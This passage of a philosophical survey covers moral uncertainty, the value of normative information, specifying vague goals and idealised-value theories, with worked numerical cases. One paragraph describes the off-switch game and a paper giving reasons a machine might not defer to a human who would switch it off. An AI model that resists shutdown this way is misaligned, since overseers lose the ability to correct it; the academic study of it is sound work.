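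Much therefore depends on a number that nobody knows. Unlike forecasters, moral philosophers don't eventually learn how well they did. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people look at how often, and by how much, study has changed their moral views before, counting only the changes that seem justified. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may instead be a sign of overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues concede that people often react too strongly to new moral arguments, but reply that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

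### Sixteen years or three months

The foundation's figures assume that a year of healthy human life has the same value whether or not hens matter. Another example in the book shows how much can depend on an assumption like this. Sophie could become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each, or work for a charity and save 100 strangers. She is 95 per cent confident that helping her family is 100 times as important as helping strangers to the same extent, and 5 per cent confident that the two are equally important.

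If saving a stranger is worth 1 on the first view, a career in law is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660. MacAskill and colleagues assume that the two views agree about how much her family matters, so on the impartial view each stranger is worth 100. Charity work has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595, which is less than 660, so she should choose law. If she learned that the impartial view was right, she would gain 10,000 − 660 = 9,340 by switching. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of that, so finding out is worth 5 per cent of the gain, or 467. She should be willing to give up 41 per cent of a forty-year career, a little over sixteen years, to study ethics if that would settle the question.

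Suppose instead that strangers matter the same amount on both views. Her family then matters less on the impartial view than she thought. Charity work is worth 100 on both views, and the law is worth 6.6 on the impartial one. If the impartial view is right, she would gain 93.4 by switching to charity work, and finding out which view is right is worth 4.67. She should now give up at most three and a half months to find out.

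Her credences are the same in both calculations, and so is what she ought to do if she is certain of the impartial view. The calculations differ only in how they convert the units of one theory into those of the other. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in a case about animal welfare. Someone who has always counted human welfare as 10,000 times as important as animal welfare, and comes to think they are equally important, may conclude either that animals matter far more than he supposed or that humans matter far less. MacAskill and colleagues treat these conclusions as two different theories and allow a person to have some credence in each.

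That answer is coherent, but it makes Sophie's reason to study ethics depend on her credences in two versions of impartiality that always imply the same choices. It is hard to know what evidence could favour one version over the other. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts the comparison of values across theories among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. Pettigrew's agent had the same problem when she tried to weigh her present utilities against her future ones.

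### Rita and the oracle

Sophie and the foundation's leader are unsure what matters, but they have no doubts about how to choose once they know. In *The Value of Normative Information* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell asks what happens to someone who has such doubts. Normative information includes facts about how one ought to choose as well as facts about what is valuable.

Rita can keep a sticker, which is worth 32 to her, or stake it on a fair coin. She wins a mug worth 96 if the coin lands heads and gets nothing otherwise. Expected utility theory implies that the gamble is worth 48 and that she should take it. The risk-weighted theory that squares each chance implies that it is worth only 24 and that she should keep the sticker. She is certain that one of these theories is correct and thinks they are equally likely. Before she chooses, an oracle offers to tell her for free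 which one it is.

If she asks, she has a one-in-four chance of 96, a one-in-four chance of nothing and an even chance of 32. These are the odds of the two-coin gamble that Buchak's agent faced, so asking has a risk-weighted value of 22 and an expected utility of 40.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Expected choiceworthiness | Russell's repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
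| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Expected choiceworthiness, which averages the first two columns, ranks asking last. Combining the two theories differently won't help. Both rank asking below gambling, so any rule that preserves the rankings they share must do the same, including voting rules and the rule of following the theory one thinks most probable.

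The value-of-information theorem doesn't apply to her, because she isn't certain that she will maximise expected utility, since the oracle may give her a reason to do something else.

Russell traces the difficulty to the cases in which a theory is false. If the oracle tells Rita that the risk-weighted theory is correct, she will keep her sticker. By expected utility theory this is a mistake that costs her 16, and the figure of 40 includes that cost. But it would be irrational for her to be guided by expected utility theory in the very cases where it is wrong. Russell therefore counts each theory's valuation only on the supposition that the theory is correct:

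Repaired value of A = Σ over theories T of p(T is correct) × (value of A according to T, given that T is correct)

If expected utility theory is correct, asking leads her to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-weighted theory is correct, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so she should ask.

Although Rita's case is about risk, the same problem arises with goals. If hens don't matter, even a free answer is bad for the foundation, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole grant would then go to the hens. Asking is therefore worth 99,000 years on that view, and 137,000 on the view that hens do matter. Weighted by the leader's credences, these figures average 99,380, which is less than the 100,000 she can have without asking. MacAskill and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their calculation in effect includes Russell's repair.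 They value her grant only by the view that hens matter once she has learned that this view is true.

The repair distinguishes the evening of reflection worth 13 from the one worth 8.2. An agent who judges her later choice by her present view of project Y is like someone who applies a moral theory to the cases where it is false.

It also has a drawback. Both of Rita's initial theories advised her not to ask, so if she should ask, neither is right about what to do under uncertainty. They can be right only about what to do once she knows the answer. Russell proves that if an agent should always welcome the complete normative truth when it might change her choice, then every theory she gives any credence must affect what she ought to do, even if only by breaking ties. So she can't just follow the correct theory, or the one she favours most. If she should always welcome partial answers too, the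 right rule must add up the theories' values, as the repaired formula does.

### Rico and the coin

It would be natural to think that normative information is valuable because all information is. Russell's second case shows that the two principles conflict. Rico is also unsure whether expected utility or risk-weighted utility is correct, and he applies the repaired rule. He can keep 23 units of utility or take a gamble whose payoff depends on two fair coins and on which theory is right. (The oracle has agreed to settle the bet.)

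| | If expected utility is correct | If risk-weighted utility is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 23 | 96 |
| Heads, then tails | 23 | 0 |
| First coin tails | 23 | 32 |

If expected utility is correct, the gamble is as good as keeping the 23. If risk-weighted utility is correct, it is the familiar two-coin gamble, worth 22. Because the gamble is worse on one theory and no better on the other, Rico should decline it.

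Before he does, he can look at the first coin. The gamble is still worth 23 on the first theory, but on the second its value rises to 24 after heads or 32 after tails, as it did for Buchak's agent. He will therefore take the gamble whatever he sees. Since looking amounts to accepting a gamble he ought to decline, he should refuse to look.

He still avoids free information even if he is almost certain that risk aversion is irrational. If he is 99 per cent sure that expected utility theory is correct, then under the repaired formula the gamble is worth 22.99 before he looks, 23.01 after heads and 23.09 after tails.

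One response is to give up the principle that normative information is always worth having. Rico can then look at the coin, but people who doubt how they ought to choose will sometimes have to turn down a free and certain answer. They will also have to give up combining theories in Russell's way. A second response is to keep the principle and accept that an agent should sometimes avoid learning ordinary facts. This would hold even if the correct theory for those who know it is expected utility theory, which never recommends such avoidance to someone certain of following it. A third response is to take the conflict as support for theories like Buchak's, on which avoiding information can be rational, but this abandons the thought that made both principles attractive. Russell doesn't know which response is right and calls the conflict "quite puzzling".

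An agent can keep both principles if she gives no credence to risk-averse theories, even if the theories she takes seriously disagree about how valuable different outcomes are. So the foundation's leader, who is unsure about hens but not about risk, can consistently welcome both facts and moral arguments. Rico's case is more a problem for reflection on how to choose than for reflection on goals. But few people who have followed the dispute over risk should be completely certain which side is right, and even slight doubt is enough for Rico's refusal.

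Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game in 2017. In this game, a machine that is unsure what a human wants can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. It expects to gain by deferring if the human chooses well. Neth's 2025 paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* gives two reasons such a machine might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what the human actually prefers.

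### Whether moral doubts should guide action

Some philosophers think that calculations like the foundation's are mistaken because uncertainty about morality shouldn't affect what one does. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, defends this view by comparing two cooks. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure that it holds syrup, but it might be arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, and in the example she is right. Carla would do wrong to use the bottle even if it holds syrup. Weatherson denies that Martha does wrong by eating the steak. In Weatherson's view, she would do wrong if eating meat were actually wrong, but the mere chance that it is wrong gives her no reason to choose the tofu.

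Weatherson first argues against the principle that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when there is a safe alternative. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle and sure that eating tofu is permissible. She also knows that she is nearly, but not completely, sure that eating steak is permissible. She can then deduce that eating steak is wrong for her, so she shouldn't be nearly sure that it is permissible. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore couldn't coherently have ordinary doubts about eating meat.

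That is a good argument against the principle, but expected choiceworthiness doesn't imply the principle. According to MacAskill and colleagues, an act can be wrong under the true moral theory and still be the appropriate choice for someone who doesn't know which theory is true, as when Susan splits the dose. Martha can therefore decide that tofu is the appropriate choice without concluding that steak is wrong. How wrong eating steak might be also matters, so she may have it if the risk is slight and she would enjoy it enough.

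Weatherson expects defenders to come up with better principles, and puts more weight on an argument about motives. Carla leaves out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. If Martha orders the tofu as a precaution, concern for cows can't fully explain her choice, since she thinks killing them for food is probably all right. She must also want to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever it turns out to be. Weatherson calls this "moral fetishism", a phrase he borrows from Michael Smith, and thinks it is an unpleasant motive.

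The objection matters for reflection on goals because, judged by her present goals, the donor gains from learning that fish matter more only if she already wants to do what is good, whatever that may be. That motive is close to the one Weatherson dislikes.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that she can care about both. It would be odd to care about children's suffering only because it is morally relevant, but someone who became convinced she was acting wrongly and felt no pressure to change what she cared about would also be lacking something. They add that even a moral fetishist can act more or less rationally given what she wants. *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* accepts the objection's premise that an act has moral worth only if the agent is responding to moral reasons, but argues that, on a plausible theory of non-ideal moral reasons, playing safe can be a way of responding to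 them.

These replies seem right about the donor, but they give the burglar no reason to reflect if he doesn't want to do what is good.

Weatherson also raises a regress problem. If we need a rule for acting when we are unsure about morality, we may be unsure about that rule too, and then we seem to need another. Russell replies that how to combine moral theories is itself a normative question, and the answer follows from the correct theory whether or not anyone is sure of it. On his additive rule, an agent should welcome information about this question as well, though she may never be certain what she ought to do.

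Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that people should do what morality actually requires, whatever they believe about it. In the paper's opening case, someone is 90 per cent sure that an act is morally required and that omitting it would be a minor wrong, but has a 10 per cent credence that the act is deeply wrong. It is natural to think that she should play safe and not do it. Harman objects that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs in this way, anyone with a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. But a sincere belief that slavery is permissible doesn't excuse a slave-owner.

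Sepielli (2017) replies in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* that a rule for acting on moral probabilities identifies what would count as a person's best attempt to do what she has objective reason to do. Such a rule can be useful even if it doesn't settle whom to blame. The slave-owner case is also less of a problem if the rule uses the credences his evidence supports instead of those he happens to have. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which credences to use.

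In an earlier thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) makes the practical objection that a person who doesn't know what is right can't follow the advice to do it. This is true, but it doesn't refute Harman, because an account of what someone should do may be correct even if she can't use it.

A better reply concerns the decision to inquire. Suppose Susan knows that she will later think hard about the moral status of chimpanzees, and she can pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded and why. If the letter would settle the matter, it would raise her expected choiceworthiness from 73.5 to 75, before subtracting the $5 cost. The gain is small because splitting the dose is already nearly as good as the right act, but $5 is little to pay where lives are concerned. MacAskill and colleagues point out that buying the letter isn't the best act on either view of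 chimpanzees. If they don't count, she would do better to treat Anne and keep the $5, and if they count fully, to treat Charlotte and keep it. So if she ought simply to do what is actually right, she ought not to buy the letter. Weatherson can agree that Carla should have the bottle tested, because her doubt is about its contents. But he seems committed to saying that Susan should choose a patient without reading the letter, although she has no idea which patient to choose.

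## Making vague goals more precise

Susan is torn between two views of chimpanzees, but each is definite enough for her to act on. Many goals are too vague for that. A student who wants a good career may know everything relevant about medicine and teaching and still be unable to choose between them, because she has never settled what would make a career good. Some philosophers think reflection helps her by making her goal more specific, without her discovering a hidden fact about value or replacing the goal with a new one.

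Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates the problem with Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changing or stopping. That sounds well worth building, but somebody had to finish deciding what to build before any supplier could bid for a part.

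### How to specify an end

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that something can serve an end either by causing it, as a drug causes relief from pain, or by being part of it, as treating patients well might be part of a good career. So a student who wants a good career can ask what one consists of as well as how to get one. Wiggins thinks Aristotle regarded working out what an end consists of as an intellectual problem.

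Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, rejects this reading and argues that Aristotle meant his denial literally. Aristotle, on this account, used "deliberation" only for practical matters within our power and thought that our ends come from nature. But Cammack allows that Aristotle may have thought people could specify their ends by some other kind of reasoning. Cammack cites Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) for the opposite extreme, that ends are all we choose.

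In 1936, John Dewey and James Tufts distinguished a person who needs a stronger will, because she knows what she should do but can't bring herself to do it, from one who needs to reflect, because she can't see how to reconcile two things she values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) takes this distinction as a starting point.

Henry Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* gives the fullest defence of this kind of reflection. Its chapter *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) treats specification as an alternative both to deducing an act from a rule and to finding a means. The student might decide that a good career is one in which she helps people directly and has time for a family. She couldn't have deduced this from the idea of a good career alone, and it isn't a means to one either.

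She could have specified the goal in many other ways, so she needs a way to avoid choosing arbitrarily. Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that she choose the version that best fits the rest of her ends. If she also wants to live near her parents and keep playing in an orchestra, a version of "a good career" that requires constant travel fits badly.

This test is useful, but it doesn't assess her other ends. A burglar could pass it by specifying what he means by a good haul so that it fits with his wish for a quiet life.

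It can also be hard to tell when someone has stopped specifying a goal and started acquiring a new one. In the 2008 version of *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz contrasts a career with exercise. Someone who wants exercise has to do something specific, such as running or riding a stationary bicycle, and can choose between them by considering his knees, the time and whether the noise will wake the neighbours. When he runs, he is still pursuing the goal of getting exercise. But someone who wants to settle on a career achieves that goal by choosing one, and may end up with a new final goal. In *Ultimate ends*, a later chapter of his 1994 book, Richardson also argues that rational deliberation can extend beyond filling in a goal's details to adopting an ultimate end.

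### Acting before the values are reconciled

Sometimes a person has to act while her values still conflict. The philosopher Isaac Levi argues in *Hard Choices* that an act can then be rational without being the best one, as long as it is what he calls admissible. According to London and Mohseni, his procedure is to list the relevant values, consider every way of weighting them, and count an act as admissible if it comes out best on at least one weighting.

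Suppose the student values both helping people and free time, and rates three jobs as follows.

| | Helping people | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | 10 | 2 |
| Part-time librarian | 2 | 10 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 |

If she gives free time a weight of w and helping people a weight of 1 − w, the doctor's job is worth 10 − 8w, the librarian's 2 + 8w and the teacher's 5. For any w, the doctor's or the librarian's job is worth at least 6, so teaching is inadmissible, although it looks like a sensible compromise. If teaching scored 7 on both values, it would be best for w between 3/8 and 5/8, and therefore admissible. When several jobs are admissible, she can use a further value to choose between them, such as living near her parents.

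Levi says somebody might be in this position because she has not had time to reconcile her values, or because there is no single correct rate at which to trade one for the other. London and Mohseni add that some moral theories forbid such trades. A Kantian, for example, may think that putting a price on a person violates that person's dignity.

Levi treats inquiry into values as a search for the right weights. London and Mohseni instead consider what happens when the agent examines the options more closely.

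### An orange with two uses

In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and both claim it. They can divide it, or fight over it and risk getting nothing. Whatever one of them gains, the other seems to lose. When they talk, they learn that the arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more of the trees, while the baker wants the rind for pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than they expected to do by dividing the orange.

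To model this, London and Mohseni adapt Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory. In this theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. The arborist can divide "share the orange" into "share it and give the baker the rind" and "share it and give the baker the flesh". They define value refinement as replacing an option with more specific versions and valuing each one separately. The model can also accommodate an option that nobody has thought of yet, if the agent's list includes "something else" and she later divides that option.

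Suppose an agent is about to refine an option A into two versions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give them, and let q be the probability that she would carry out the first version if she did A. She doesn't yet know these figures, but London and Mohseni require her expectations to satisfy:

Present value of A = expected value of [q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

In other words, she can't expect to think better or worse of the whole option once she has looked at it closely. If she expected to value it at 12, she should value it at 12 already. They also assume that she gives some credence to the two versions differing in value, and that she might carry out either.

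They prove that, under these conditions, refining the option she now thinks best strictly raises the expected value of her choice. Suppose the student values medicine at 10 because she would be equally likely to end up in a specialism worth 14 or one worth 6. Once she distinguishes the two, she can choose the first and gain 4.

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never smaller than a weighted average of them, and is strictly larger if the numbers differ and both have some weight. By the first assumption, the expected value of the weighted average equals the option's present value, so the expected value of the larger number must be higher. Any other options she has cannot lower this expected value.

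She can expect to gain from making a goal more precise even if she doesn't know beforehand what she will find. If there is an even chance that the medical specialisms are worth 14 and 6 and an even chance that both are worth 10, refining the goal of medicine has an expected value of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, a gain of 2. But refining an option that isn't her best may gain her nothing. If teaching is worth 5 and divides into versions worth 7 and 3, she will still choose medicine, which is worth 10.

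Refinement always brings a gain, unlike free information, which can turn out to be worthless, because the agent is assumed to have some chance of otherwise carrying out the worse version. If the student would have a nine in ten chance of ending up in the better specialism anyway, medicine is already worth 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 6 = 13.2, and refining it gains her only 0.8.

She may also have a chance to refine her goal later. A medical student can think about specialisms when she has to choose one. So the theorem gives her a reason to distinguish the versions of her goal before she commits to one, which may be years after she chooses medicine.

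### When to stop refining

If refining is free, each further round that meets the conditions raises the expected value. London and Mohseni also consider a fixed cost for each round, with expected gains that shrink steadily towards zero. The agent should then continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If successive rounds would gain the student 4, 2, 1 and ever smaller amounts, and each costs 1.5, she should refine twice, for a net gain of 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

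The rule depends on the gains shrinking. If they don't, it can stop her too early, as it would have stopped the donor from asking for her two references.

London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize". With costs, the first stage may be empty.

### A way out of some dilemmas

Refinement can also help someone who doesn't know how to weigh her values. Suppose a woman has bad news for a friend. She rates telling him at 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, and keeping quiet at 2 for honesty and 6 for compassion. Then she notices that she could tell him by letter or in person.

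| | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him by letter | 7 | −1 |
| Tell him in person | 9 | 7 |
| Keep quiet | 2 | 6 |

If she was equally likely to do it either way, these figures average to her original ratings. Telling him in person is better than both alternatives on both values, so she can choose it without deciding how to weigh honesty against compassion. This would suit Levi's agents, and also the Kantian who refuses to trade one value for the other.

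London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing an option like this, provided the agent already gives some probability to a range of results in which one version is best on every value. They call this condition mild, and it probably is, but the conclusion follows almost automatically from it. The probability of finding such a version could be one in a million, and if none turns up, she still faces the same dilemma with more options.

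### Opponents who turn out to agree

London and Mohseni extend the argument to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose two stallholders each choose between a north and a south market. The first takes 10 from the second if they choose the same market and loses 10 to the second if they don't. In equilibrium, each chooses between the markets at random with equal chances and has an expected gain of 0.

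Now he notices two ways of trading at the north market. One will turn out 1 better for him than expected and the other 1 worse. The same is true for her, wherever she goes, but the way that is better for him may be worse for her. He still goes north half the time, and uses only the way that is better for him. If it is also better for her, each of them gains 0.5 on average. If it is worse for her, he gains 0.5 and she loses 0.5. When both cases are equally likely, their expected total rises from 0 to 0.5, and all of the increase goes to him.

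This example shows why the theorem applies to the players' total payoff and gives no guarantee for any individual player. The theorem compares the best equilibrium before refinement with the best one afterwards, and assumes that the players have the same beliefs about what refinement will reveal. London and Mohseni exclude games such as chess and poker, whose rules guarantee that the players' interests stay opposed.

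Their main statement of the theorem requires only that the changes in the two players' payoffs aren't perfectly opposed, which isn't enough. Suppose the changes are three times as large for her as for him, and the version that is better for him is nearly always worse for her. He still gains 0.5, but she usually loses 1.5, so refinement lowers their expected total payoff. The proof in their appendix rules this out by assuming that whatever is better for one player doesn't tend to be worse for the other. It also treats the two versions as interchangeable beforehand.

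Refinement can do harm in games that aren't zero-sum to begin with. The car dealer could treat "try a trick" as a single option, worth less to him than an honest sale. If he openly splits it into the trick that works and the trick that fails, the customer stops trusting him, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

### Dividing more than one thing

The orange example is a bargaining problem. London and Mohseni use John Nash's solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. At first the parties can vary only the share of the orange that each gets, and they settle on half each. After refining, they can divide the seeds and the rind separately. If one party cares only about the seeds and the other only about the rind, each gets everything they want instead of half.

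The theorem is that both sides' expected payoffs rise when they might turn out to care about the parts in different proportions. It assumes that the two sides start in symmetrical positions and that each part brings diminishing returns. London and Mohseni add that the expected gains are largest when the two sides' preferences differ as much as possible, because each can then give up what the other wants most.

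The conclusion is plausible for the orange, but it doesn't hold for every case that meets these conditions. Suppose a brother and sister inherit some land and a well, which has more water than the two of them need. Each values the land at 50 and the water at 50. Half of everything is worth 75 to each, 25 for half the land and the full 50 for half the water, since half the water is plenty.

On reflection, the brother finds that he was right. The sister has a one in four chance of finding that she cares only about the water, which is then worth 100 to her. Otherwise, she finds that the land is worth about 67 and the water about 33. Her original figures are the averages of these, as the model requires. If she cares only about the water, he gets all the land, for a total of 100. If she cares more about the land, Nash's solution gives him only a quarter of it, for a total of 62.5. His expected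 payoff is therefore 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 62.5 = 71.9, less than the 75 he would have had without refining, while hers rises to 87.5. (Strictly, the theorem requires every extra drop of water to be worth something, but the amount can be too small to affect the result.)

The proof wrongly treats refinement as only adding new agreements. Here it also changes what the old agreements are worth to the sister, and so how much land she gets. The proof also relies on the false assumption that a larger choice of agreements never lowers either side's payoff under Nash's solution. Suppose the solution gives each side 75, and a new agreement would give them 100 and 70. The new agreement raises the product of their payoffs from 5,625 to 7,000, so the solution moves to it and the second side loses 5.

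### Clearer values or finer options

The arborist wanted seeds from the beginning, and the baker wanted rind. To benefit from their conversation, they only had to notice that they could divide the orange in more than one way. They didn't have to change or clarify their goals. The theorem for a single agent also concerns the splitting of acts, so it applies equally to someone whose goals are already perfectly precise.

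We can separate the two benefits in the student's case. Suppose teaching is worth 9 and medicine is worth 10 on average. Medicine has two specialisms that she hasn't distinguished, and she would be equally likely to enter either. She also isn't sure how much medicine matters to her, so the specialisms are equally likely to be worth either 16 and 12 or 8 and 4.

| What reflection does for her | Expected value of her choice |
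|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Shows how much medicine matters to her | 11.5 |
| Lets her choose the better specialism | 12 |
| Does both | 12.5 |

In the second row, she chooses medicine if it is worth 14 on average and teaching if medicine is worth only 6. She benefits here from learning about her values, and the ordinary value-of-information theorem already covers this benefit if she can treat those values as facts to be learned. London and Mohseni mention earlier work by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot that models uncertainty about values in this way. In the third row, she benefits from having a finer set of options. London and Mohseni's own theorem extends the account to this benefit, which she would get even if she learned nothing about what she cared about.

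Their title is still partly justified, because an agent who distinguishes two versions of an act has to decide how much she values each, which she may never have considered. The baker might have had no opinion about owning the rind without the rest of the fruit. People often find out what they care about by comparing specific possibilities.

### If valuations drift

The calculation also assumes that the student's later valuations are worth acting on. Suppose both specialisms are worth 10 by her present goals, but she expects that an evening's thought will leave her with a passing enthusiasm for one, which she will then value at 14, and a distaste for the other, which she will value at 6. The average is still 10, so the premise holds and the theorem implies a gain of 4, even though she gains nothing by her present goals.

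She could even do worse than if she had left the matter to chance. If the specialisms are worth 11 and 9 by her present goals, and she will be enthusiastic about the second, she will choose it and get 9, while a random choice would give her 10 on average. Random mistakes have a similar effect, because someone who picks whichever version looks best tends to pick one that she has overrated.

Under London and Mohseni's premise, the student can't expect to value medicine as a whole more highly tomorrow than she does today, which rules out drift in a predictable direction. But the premise constrains only the average, so her valuations of the specialisms can still drift in opposite directions if the changes cancel out. To rule this out too, she would need to defer to her later valuation of each specialism. If she supposes that she will value one at 14, her best estimate of its value now must also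 be 14.

London and Mohseni seem to intend something like this. They say that the changes they model come from a person specifying more precisely what she is already committed to, not from experiences that transform her preferences. An agent who knows that her reflection will only make her goals more precise can rely on the theorem. If she fears that it will give her new goals, she has to judge the change by her current ones, and the theorem doesn't help her do that.

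It is also unclear whether the theorem supports the philosophers who think that specifying a goal discovers nothing. Suppose the student's present goals don't favour either specialism, and she decides that a good career means treating the same patients for many years. General practice is then worth 14 to her and surgery 6. The figure of 14 doesn't estimate any fact about her values that held before she decided, and she could have decided the other way and been just as pleased with surgery. So she can't count the 4 units as a gain. She has still benefited, because she can now apply for a post. If she chose this version of her goal because it fits her other aims, the job is also less likely to interfere with them.

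## Adopting the values one would hold after reflection

Many philosophers think that something about the student settled what a good career was before she decided, so that in deciding she could discover it. On their view, what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, and there is a fact about this even if she has no idea what it is. Her idealised values are the ones she would hold after some specified process of learning and reflection. If these values are the standard, an agent can wonder whether project Y is really worth 20 without believing that some aims are better regardless of what anyone wants.

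### Brandt, Railton and Smith

New information often changes what people want, and Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples in which the change is obviously an improvement. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged no longer wants this after learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused.

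In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) wonders whether people find the proposal attractive because they confuse it with correcting mistakes about means. The thirsty man wanted water all along and was wrong only about what was in the glass. A theory of idealised values also has to correct what people want for its own sake and settle conflicts between those wants.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect what she wants. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Someone who hoards money because she grew up poor might stop once she has taken in that she is now secure. But if she still wanted to hoard, her desire would pass the test, however odd it seemed to other people.

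An informed person may not want for herself what would be good for someone less informed. Someone who knows everything, for example, has no use for a textbook. Peter Railton therefore argued in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

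Michael Smith applied the idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do, in her actual circumstances, if she were fully rational. Full rationality requires true beliefs, and desires that fit together as well as possible. Smith expects all fully rational people to agree about what to do in given circumstances. If Smith is right, the burglar would stop wanting his neighbours' silver after reflecting well enough. Railton's account of a person's good doesn't imply this, since an informed burglar might still want the silver.

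### Why improve a desire before counting it?

David Enoch argued in 2005 that these philosophers have no good reason to idealise. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as good as an accurate one. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why she should improve them first.

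Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire should count only if the person understands what the option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster might clean her palate between flavours, and whoever runs the test might vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. Both want to be sure that she is reacting to the ice cream, and neither needs to think that there is a correct favourite apart from her reaction.

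This is a good reason to give people accurate information about their options. It doesn't obviously justify the other improvements that philosophers have proposed, such as calm or empathy. A calm person and an angry person may understand an insult equally well but want to respond differently. Carlsmith asks why we should trust our calm judgments over our agitated ones if there is no independent truth that calm helps us see.

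### One adviser for many lives

The ice-cream test works because eating one flavour doesn't change the taster's preferences, whereas choosing a life might. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could take in all the lives open to her. An ideal adviser would need to know what each life is like for the person living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already argued that this approach is unworkable.

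Suppose the adviser has to compare life in a closed convent with life as a touring musician. The writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's argument, *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways she could learn about them by experience. She could live one after the other and remember both. But if she toured first, she would enter the convent with memories of applause, so she wouldn't find out what it was like for a nun who had never toured. Or she could forget the first life before starting the second and recover all her memories at the end.

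In the second case she may remember conflicting verdicts. Perhaps as a nun she rated the convent at 9 and music at 3, and as a musician she rated the convent at 2 and music at 8. If she gives the verdicts equal weight, both lives score 5.5. Any other weights would favour one life, and she can't find the right weights just by remembering more.

Rosati doubts that anyone could be such an adviser. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the worry with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Most people would need a particular kind of personality to appreciate each life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not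 that she is impossible.

Several replies that Gwern reports lower the standard the adviser has to meet. Stephen Campbell argues that her ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa thinks she can judge a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Gwern adds that no method of making moral decisions would pass if it had to be infallible.

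One reader of the summary imagined Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. We can surely tell that Alice has the better day. Another reader suggested that two lives may be incomparable if some informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. Together these comments suggest a modest version of the theory, on which idealised values rule out many bad lives but don't rank all the good ones, so it may be little help to someone choosing between the convent and the tour.

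### Advice the actual person may not care about

Even a coherent adviser might not represent the person she advises. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The adviser can't understand how much it hurts people to have their faults pointed out unless she feels some sympathy for them. If the actual person feels no sympathy, she may not care what her sympathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of himself who loves it would order the chocolate pie.

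Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether people would care what their advisers wanted. He also points out that the objection applies to advisers who know everything, and that Rosati might accept one who knows only as much as the person herself could learn. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If so, we would still need some way to decide which limitations to leave in place after giving up full information.

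Rosati also objects that the theory identifies a person with her present motives, even though her ideal may be to become someone quite different. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting her ideals among her motives. This works for someone who wishes she were kinder, but it doesn't help Norlin's unsympathetic person unless she has a wish like that.

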